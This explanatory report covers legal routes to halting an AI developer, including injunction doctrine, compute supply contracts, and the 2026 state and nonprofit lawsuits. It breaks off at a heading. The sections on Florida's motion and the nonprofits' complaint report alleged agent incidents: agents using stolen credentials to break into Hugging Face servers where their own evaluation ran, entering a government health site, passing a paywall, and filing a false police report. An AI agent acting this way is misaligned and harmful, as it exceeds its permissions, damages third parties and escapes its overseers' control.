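# Legal ways to halt an AI developer's deployment, and limits on compute suppliers cutting off service

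## What a halt could mean and who could bring it about

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general-purpose AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, then run the finished models on similar chips to answer users' requests. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Much of the computing capacity behind them, known as compute, belongs to compute providers, the cloud companies and data centre owners that rent it out. A developer therefore depends on its suppliers as well as on the courts and governments that have authority over it. As of December 2026, no single statute settles whether a court or government can make a developer stop, or whether a supplier may stop it by choosing to cut off service. The relevant law is spread across court orders, export controls, AI statutes, free-speech doctrine, supply contracts, competition law and insolvency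 law. Most of it is American, because the leading developers and most of the disputes are in the United States.

### Four things a developer might have to stop

A halt could stop a developer from training a model, releasing it, serving it to customers (which engineers call inference), or using it internally. Training may tie up a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and developers often use models internally before release to write code and do research. An order against one of these activities would not necessarily affect the others. A developer barred from selling a new model could still use it in-house, and a ban on new training runs would leave every existing model in service.

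Anyone with an account can check whether a model is available, so a regulator or plaintiff would notice almost at once if a developer breached an order against releasing or serving it. Training and internal use are much harder to see from outside, and company accounts give only a rough idea of them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) analyzes the IPO prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of the year, and free users perhaps another 7%. The remaining two thirds or so went to training, research and the staff's own use of its model, Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, and a reader of the prospectus could not tell whether a large training run was under way.

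*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that compute providers' billing records and technical data on how their hardware is running are likely enough to distinguish a large training run from inference at scale, and to estimate how much computation each has used. Without access to the customer's code or data, a provider cannot check finer details, such as what data went into the training. Presumably it would also struggle to tell inference for paying customers from inference for the developer's own staff, since both are the same kind of work for the chips.

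The same limits apply to cutting off service. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's whole account as "highly feasible", because suppliers control the hardware and do this routinely. They judged that suppliers could not yet cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though some technical work might change that. Between the two are milder steps, such as shutting down a single suspicious workload or reducing the customer's capacity. So a supplier could end a training run on its own machines, or everything the customer does there, but it would need the developer's help to remove one named model and leave the rest running.

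A release is different again, because it is a decision and uses no machines itself. A supplier can only refuse the capacity needed to run the new model afterwards. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even that refusal achieves little, because other people can run their own copies elsewhere.

### How developers get their compute

In ordinary cloud service, the simplest arrangement, the provider owns the building, chips and network, and the customer rents machines remotely. Frontier developers need more certainty, so they reserve capacity years ahead and sometimes rent a whole site. According to *What Akamai's reported Anthropic deal means for legal-AI vendor risk* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, with over 220,000 Nvidia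 chips.

A developer can also lease chips and data centres separately. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips from one company and puts them in dedicated data centres that another company runs for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic commits to the building first and the chips later. The first such facility opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic essentially standing up its own data centres. That seems right operationally, but on paper most of it still belongs to others. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases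 that were signed but had not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion. The arrangement spreads the power to cut off supply among a chip lessor, a landlord, an operator and an electricity supplier.

Some companies own their data centres. Google runs its own, and Heim and colleagues mention Meta as a company that supplies compute mainly to itself. Such a developer has no outside provider that could suspend its account, so Heim and colleagues argue that any duties on compute providers should also cover companies that supply themselves.

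### Why losing one supplier need not stop a developer

Until early 2025 Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). While that lasted, one company's decision could in principle have taken away most of OpenAI's computing. Anthropic in 2026 is the opposite case. These are the deals that it described in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware compiled them:

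| Supplier | What it provides | Stated amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs (Google's AI chips) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, from 2026 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | More TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 |
| SpaceX's AI subsidiary (formerly xAI) | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
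| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips in its Azure cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 |

There are smaller compute deals too. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year contract with a company named Volta. Akamai, a network company, disclosed a seven-year, $1.8 billion commitment from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg and The Information identified as Anthropic.

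Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work across four families of chips and several clouds, and it manages them as a single pool. Forlini notes that this software makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Signing with many suppliers would not help much if each could run only its own share of the work. A supplier that withdrew would determine how much capacity Anthropic lost, but Anthropic could choose, within technical limits, which activity to cut. It could take capacity away from research to keep Claude running for customers, or protect a training run and limit customers' use.

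Anthropic could also buy replacement compute. The Colossus 1 deal promised access within 30 days. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute, which was the main reason it fell back into an operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Short-term capacity costs considerably more than capacity under long contracts, but Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash at the end of September (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026).

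Richard Werner, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) that frontier training is hard to move between providers. Engineers tune a model family to a particular chip and its software, and moving it takes a lot of work and may reduce performance. Werner thinks this is also true of inference, but less so. A supplier that withdrew during a training run could therefore wreck the run even if the developer's other business continued.

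Spare capacity is also scarce. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor.

The suppliers also differ in size. Google's chips account for a little over half of the money in the table, but Broadcom leases out a large part of them, so Google ending its own cloud service would not by itself end those leases. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five compute deals with the biggest stated amounts would cost Anthropic an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. SpaceX's share, at its full monthly rate, is about $37 billion, more than a third. In a draft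 prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute. Such warnings are standard in prospectuses, so this one is weak evidence of how likely that is.

Losing one large supplier would probably slow Anthropic down and might end a training run, but it seems unlikely to take Claude away from customers altogether. Losing several at once could do that, though suppliers who agreed with one another to withdraw would have to consider competition law. A small developer with one cloud account has none of this protection, because a single supplier acting alone could cut it off.

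### Who can act, and with what

A judge can issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties for contempt. Judges act only when someone brings a case, and an injunction binds only the parties and those who act together with them, not the whole industry.

A government agency can issue an order under a power a legislature has given it, usually without first winning a lawsuit. The company may challenge the order afterwards but must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends it. An export order of this type took two models offline in June 2026.

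Legislatures can impose a moratorium, which is a ban for a set time or until some condition is met. Companies can also agree to one among themselves.

A compute provider can suspend its service, which leaves the contract in place, or terminate the contract. It can do either without prior permission if the contract allows it or if the provider is willing to pay damages for breach.

A company that files for bankruptcy in the United States can keep operating, though bankruptcy comes up as a way to halt a developer because people expect insolvent companies to close. The filing triggers an automatic stay, enforced by the bankruptcy court, that stops creditors' actions against the company.

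A judge, an agency or a legislature could in principle try to halt any of the four activities, but could check compliance unaided only for release and service. To police a ban on training, they would need the developer's own reports, inspectors, or a compute provider's records. For a developer like Anthropic, they would need records from many providers. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers could escape detection by splitting a run among several providers, though they also wrote that large training runs needed chips in one physical place, which would limit such splitting. That constraint may be loosening. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a data centre in Atlanta that it planned to link with one in Wisconsin as a single supercomputer.

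### How much each kind of authority proves

Legal material on halting AI varies greatly in strength but is easily cited as if it were all equally strong. Ranked roughly from strongest to weakest, it includes an order that took effect, a court ruling, a statutory power that nobody has used, a signed contract, a pending claim and a bill.

A developer's compliance with an order shows that a halt can happen, but leaves open whether the order was lawful. Companies sometimes comply and negotiate, and then no court reviews the order. An order that stops service is also poor evidence that the same agency could stop training.

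A court ruling settles what the law required on one set of facts. In the United States, a trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, and an appeal may reverse it. Many of the rulings that matter here come early in a case, when the judge decides only whether to keep things as they are until trial. That decision involves predicting who will win, and the prediction may be wrong. A judge may also refuse to stop a company for a reason as narrow as the plaintiff's failure to show urgent harm.

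If a power has been enacted but never used, its legal text specifies who may act, against whom and under what conditions. Nobody yet knows how strictly the regulator will read those conditions or whether the power would survive a constitutional challenge. The regulator may also lack the staff or technical access to use it.

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. The public has no rights under it, so a statute is more useful for deciding whether the public can halt a developer. The contract is the first thing to read to find out whether a supplier may cut off its customer, but it leaves doubt about whether service will stop. A supplier with a right to terminate may have strong commercial reasons never to use it, and the customer may persuade a court to make the supplier keep providing service during the dispute.

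A complaint filed in court is one side's account, and anyone can file one and ask for whatever remedy they want. If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the claim gains a little weight. But US courts take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the refusal means only that the legal theory might succeed if those allegations are proved.

Bills have no legal force, but they can show what their sponsors believe is missing from the law. A legislator who proposes to give an agency the power to block a model's release usually thinks that no agency has it now. Sponsors can be wrong about existing law, but a large number of such bills is some evidence of a gap.

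## What courts require before ordering a company to stop

An American plaintiff who proves that a company broke the law normally gets money. The plaintiff must ask separately for an order to stop, and a judge may refuse it even when the company clearly broke the law. Most requests to restrain AI companies have been for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Judges have granted several, but none that took a frontier model out of service.

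### The test for an order before trial

The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case. Environmental groups had won restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the noise could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy challenged and held that plaintiffs must show four things: they are likely to win the case, they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships favours them, and the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it.

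Until then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm from a plaintiff with a strong case. The Supreme Court rejected that, and its stricter wording makes it harder to stop an AI developer because of a disaster that might happen. A plaintiff who convinces the judge that a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would still fall short on an ordinary reading of "likely", however bad the catastrophe would be. The plaintiff's best reply is probably that exposure to such a risk is already a harm.

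Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so Ninth Circuit law applies to many of the federal cases against them. The Ninth Circuit uses a sliding scale, which Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about who should win can still get an order if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour, irreparable harm is likely, and the order serves the public interest. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, dropped a similar scale after *Winter*.

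The sliding scale helps plaintiffs with new legal theories about AI, because untested law easily raises serious questions. The balance of hardships is more difficult for them, because a developer can point to an enormous loss from any order that stops a whole model, though to almost none from an order that blocks one account.

State courts have their own tests. California judges consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. In both federal and state courts, a plaintiff who needs a faster ruling can ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts days or weeks, until a fuller hearing. The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction decision before the case ends.

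### Final orders, bonds and how far an order can go

A plaintiff who wins at trial must still justify an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent, and the appeals court applied its usual rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction unless the case is exceptional. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. It held that the plaintiff must show that the injury is irreparable, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy added, in a separate opinion, that money may well be enough when the patented invention is a small component of a larger product and its owner mainly wants leverage in negotiations. Lower courts have since applied *eBay* well beyond patents, and a developer could make a similar argument against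 a copyright owner whose works are a tiny share of the training data.

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to put up a bond, in an amount the judge thinks proper, to cover the company's losses if the order proves to have been wrong. Those losses could be very large for a frontier developer. CNN Chile put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, and at that rate an order that stopped all of its sales would cost it about $850 million a week. Few private plaintiffs could cover that with a bond. Judges can set a low bond or none at all, as the trial judge did when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. The company then usually cannot recover its losses, even if it wins on appeal.

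Rule 65 also requires an order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the company to another document. An order to "stop developing dangerous AI" would be too vague. An order also binds those who knowingly act together with the company, so a compute provider that knowingly helped the company run a forbidden training job could itself be in contempt.

More recently, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably have no power to grant relief broader than each plaintiff needs. Several judges had issued nationwide orders blocking President Trump's restriction of birthright citizenship. The case concerned orders against the government, but the justices reasoned from the general powers of federal courts, so the same limit presumably protects companies. It does not bind state courts, and it still allows class actions.

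How much *CASA* protects a developer depends on whether a judge can give the plaintiff complete relief without also giving it to others. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The only useful order is to turn the music down, which benefits the whole street. A woman being stalked by a chatbot user can get complete relief from an order against that user's account. Someone who objects to a model existing at all is like the person suing over the music, because no order could protect them alone. *CASA* would not bar an order halting the model, but the judge would have to weigh the harm to everyone who uses it.

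### When a government sues

Government plaintiffs often do not have to prove irreparable harm, the hardest of the four requirements. Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, obtain a preliminary injunction if the judge, after weighing the equities and the agency's chance of success, finds that an order would be in the public interest. The section does not mention irreparable harm, and the agency does not have to post a bond. Such rules reflect the view that Congress has already decided that the forbidden conduct harms the public. An agency suing for the public also has no private loss that money could repay.

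After Starbucks fired workers during a union drive in Memphis, a court applied a looser test and ordered the company to reinstate them at the federal labour board's request. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* that an agency must pass the traditional four-part test unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. To stop an AI developer without passing that test, a federal agency would therefore need a statute that clearly exempts it, as well as evidence of a violation.

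California's state courts make it easier for public bodies to get injunctions. Under a 1983 California Supreme Court ruling, if a government will probably win under a law that expressly allows injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The judge weighs the two harms afresh only if the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The state attorney general could use this presumption against a San Francisco developer that had broken such a law.

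Companies have already lost whole models, though small ones, in government cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a federal case over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children. The agreed court order required the company to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. Because the company consented, no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced it to destroy them.

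### What judges refused in 2025

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, she wrote that this kind of relief was "extraordinary and rarely granted" because Musk wanted the final result of the case on a thin record and without a trial.

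Musk's case depended on whether a charitable trust existed. The judge thought that some of the emails in evidence were "highly suggestive", but according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the question "a toss-up", which fell short of the likelihood of success he had to show. She denied the injunction but offered an expedited trial, because an unlawful conversion could do real damage to the public. An injunction would not have stopped OpenAI's models from running, so the ruling is only indirect evidence about halting a model.

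The music publishers' case against Anthropic dealt more directly with training. Universal Music, Concord and other publishers sued over song lyrics and asked Judge Eumi Lee to stop Anthropic from training future models on lyrics they own. The two sides had already resolved the part of the motion about lyrics in Claude's answers. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, a law firm's analysis of the order, notes that the publishers did not ask Anthropic to retrain any existing model or take one off the market. Judge Lee still denied the request on 25 March 2025.

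The judge objected first to the scope of the proposed injunction. The publishers could not tell her how many songs it would cover, the list kept growing, and they offered no definite way for Anthropic to work out which lyrics to avoid. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) quotes her as calling the request "elusive and poorly defined".

She also found no irreparable harm. The damage to the publishers' reputation seemed to come from Claude's answers rather than from training, and the parties had already dealt with the answers. The publishers did not support their claim that training reduced the fees they earned from lyric websites, which do not compete with Claude. Money could probably have made up for any lost fees. She did not decide whether training on the lyrics was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

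Other copyright owners who object to training will probably have the same difficulty over harm, because a licence fee is an obvious measure of their loss. The largest defeat for a developer so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, fits this pattern because it ended in a payment. The judge held Anthropic liable for piracy but not for training itself, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, writes that this was the only copyright ruling to have brought an AI company major liability by May 2026.

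### Names and accounts

Judge Lee did restrain an AI company less than a year later. In February 2026, at the request of Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, she barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its Sora video generator (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). In April another judge in the same district barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices. OpenAI had announced in February that it was dropping the name, but the judge questioned the company's sincerity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). An earlier restraining order in that case had survived an appeal.

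Trademark owners have an advantage the music publishers lacked. Since 2020, a federal statute has required judges to presume irreparable harm once the owner shows it is likely to win. A name is also easy to describe in an order, and OpenAI could change it without altering the model.

A state court issued the order that intervened most in a chatbot's service. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco as Jane Doe. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions, and that he had used it to produce fake psychological reports about her and encode a death threat. Police had arrested him in January on four felony counts. A criminal court found him unfit for trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release because the state had been slow to transfer him there.

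On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May. He also told the company to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the accounts on 8 April, so it had to do almost nothing to comply with the suspension order. Doe still wanted the order because, she said, OpenAI had banned the man in August 2025 after its safety system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons", then let him back the next day.

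The Decoder reports that her lawsuit also sought to make OpenAI stop offering therapy through ChatGPT and prevent it from producing diagnostic reports on identifiable people. Granting those requests would have changed the product for everyone, and the emergency order did not include them.

Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar who specialises in free speech, objected to the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. The user was not a party to the case, so nobody presented his side. According to Volokh's research assistant, who listened to the hearing, the judge did not discuss the user's right to free speech. OpenAI did raise it, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI argued that blocking the user from ChatGPT for every purpose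 would be too broad in the same way.

Volokh accepts that OpenAI could have chosen to close the account itself, since the First Amendment restrains only the government, but a court order is government action. He allows that some emergency order of this kind may be justifiable, especially after a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. He objects mostly to the procedure. That objection would be stronger against an order covering a whole model, because it would affect the speech of millions of users who are not before the court.

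### Two products, two answers about who acts

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can shop for users. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, then sued in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had gathered there and certify that it had complied.

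The injunction never took effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it until the appeal was over. The appeals court struck it down on 4 August. Smith reasoned that the statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that on these facts the person was the user, whose own browser contacted Amazon, and the agent was a tool. Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was also weak. The company feared a worse shopping experience and cited security risks that, according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce. Smith added that an injunction against probably lawful conduct would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

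That last remark might encourage developers, but the ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court said its decision does not extend to other facts or other laws, and that it expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its agent does. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's comment, thinks judges will now look closely at how much the software company contributes, and will treat the company as the one who acted if its contribution crosses a threshold that is still undefined.

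A Dutch judge had rejected a similar defence in March 2026. At the end of 2025 Musk's social network X let users edit posted pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and many used it to make people appear undressed without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, sued xAI and two X companies.

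xAI argued that users make the images and that Grok is merely their tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the abuse. The different outcomes owe something to the different laws. The American judges had to apply the word "accesses" in a mainly criminal statute, which they read narrowly. The Dutch judge relied on data protection law and on a general duty of care.

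xAI's lawyers wrote on 9 March that they rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make undressing images. Offlimits showed that on the same day it had got Grok to make a video undressing a real man from a photograph, without checking whether he had agreed. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) forbids xAI to produce undressing images of people who live in the Netherlands without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The penalty for a breach is €100,000 a day for each of the three companies, up to €10 million each. Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that the claimants wanted a worldwide ban, which the judge did not grant. But the ban on undressing images covers Dutch residents wherever the images circulate.

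The judgment also bars X from offering Grok on its platform at all for as long as Grok breaches the bans on images. The companies had told the judge that they could not technically guarantee complete compliance. A ban on one kind of output can therefore become a ban on a whole service if the developer cannot reliably prevent that output.

The judge made the order enforceable immediately, so an appeal alone would not suspend it. Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, said he was certain Grok's makers would appeal and that higher penalties could follow if the current ones proved too low (*Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*, Welingelichte Kringen).

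### How well the pattern holds

Most of these cases suggest that judges restrain a name, an account or a type of image more readily than a model. The breadth of a request or order does not fully explain the results, though. The publishers' request failed because nobody could define it, even though it would have left every existing Claude model in service. Amazon's order covered only one shop, but it fell because Perplexity had probably broken no law. The requests that succeeded mostly concerned an act that the judge could describe in a sentence and that existing law clearly forbade, and the harm was one that money could not adequately repair.

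In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The judges found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, treated the memorised text inside the models as unlawful copies, and ordered the company to stop. OpenAI could still appeal. Filtering ChatGPT's answers would not remove a copy stored in a model's weights, so an order like this could force a developer to alter or withdraw the model itself. The case still concerned nine identified songs, and Judge Lee could not get a list like that from the American publishers.

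Wilf-Townsend argues that courts have been so slow that businesses now depend on AI models, and that a judge will find it very difficult to make a ruling that could wreck the industry. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had over 1,300 docket entries and no resolution in sight. Few rulings yet test Wilf-Townsend's prediction about judges, but it fits the *Winter* test, in which the dependence of customers and investors would count under both hardship and the public interest.

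Preliminary injunctions are the quick exception, and developers seek them too. Anthropic won one against the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. xAI was less successful in Minnesota, the first American state to ban AI-generated fake nude images. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that a federal judge left the ban in force in September while xAI's constitutional challenge continues. A company that wants a court to restore its hosting must meet the same four requirements, as the social network Parler had to when it sued Amazon Web Services in 2021.

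These plaintiffs rarely asked for an order against a frontier model, so the absence of one in the United States is weaker evidence than it looks that courts would refuse. The publishers said they did not want any model withdrawn, Doe's emergency application concerned one man's access, and Musk challenged OpenAI's corporate structure. In 2026, other plaintiffs began asking judges to freeze AI development itself.

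## The 2026 lawsuits that ask courts to freeze AI development

In the autumn of 2026, Florida, a group of eight states and four nonprofits all asked American courts to restrict the development of new AI models. California sued OpenAI in the same months over a hacking incident that Florida and the nonprofits also cite. By early December no judge had granted any of these requests, and none of the plaintiffs' allegations had been tested at trial.

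### Florida's suit against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court for Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats ChatGPT as a dangerous consumer product. Four of its ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and gave advice on murder while OpenAI advertised it to families as safe. He asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders about children's data and misleading safety claims, but he did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from building models.

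OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

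On 28 September, Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction, and this time he sought limits on development. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval from a third party. He also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop describing it as safe or reliable.

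He relies on several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) summarises his account. In July, more than 500 agents used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because part of the agents' own evaluation ran there. Hugging Face's staff watched the attack but could not stop it, even after destroying some of their own server clusters. In June, another agent had entered an Australian government website that held private healthcare information. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a routine disclosure inbox.

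OpenAI had announced on 25 September, three days before the motion, that it had paused training its most capable models. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". He also said OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the same article.

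OpenAI can use the pause to argue that an emergency order is unnecessary. Florida can reply that the company decides when to resume, and that courts generally do not refuse an injunction just because the defendant has stopped for now. In the "io" trademark case, for example, the judge restrained OpenAI from using a name that it said it had already dropped. The pause also covers only the most capable models, while the order Uthmeier wants would cover all of the company's models.

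A bigger difficulty for Florida is that the motion asks for more than the complaint does. A pretrial order is supposed to protect whatever the plaintiff could win at the end of the case. The complaint gives Uthmeier some basis for the motion, since it asks the court to end unfair practices, including offering a product "without adequate safety testing". But selling an untested chatbot in Florida is a different act from training a model in another state. He could amend the complaint to match the motion.

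### The eight states and California

On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), they allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to Hindustan Times.

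That condition would be hard to meet because no accepted test shows that a model is aligned with human values. A judge would have to choose a test or accept that the order amounts to a ban. Suing in eight courts gives the states some advantage. An injunction binds a company wherever it operates, so OpenAI would need to defeat all eight requests. But each judge might hesitate to let one state's consumer law control work done elsewhere.

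California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state can therefore start from an attack that has already happened, while much of the other plaintiffs' argument concerns future harm. It may also benefit from the presumption about harm that California courts apply to government plaintiffs. An order tailored to the incident would probably govern how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents. The state would find it harder to use the incident to justify a ban on new models.

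### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The broadest request came on 12 November, when Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs want an injunction that stops each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. They also want to prevent AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. Models already on the market would remain available.

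The nonprofits sued under one statute, California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful. These include developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. The nonprofits also cite a California statute that prevents a developer from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

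Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It also describes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote counts. These examples involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A judge would need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX, because one company's accident does not prove that another broke the law.

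Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not respond at once. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer.

### Public nuisance

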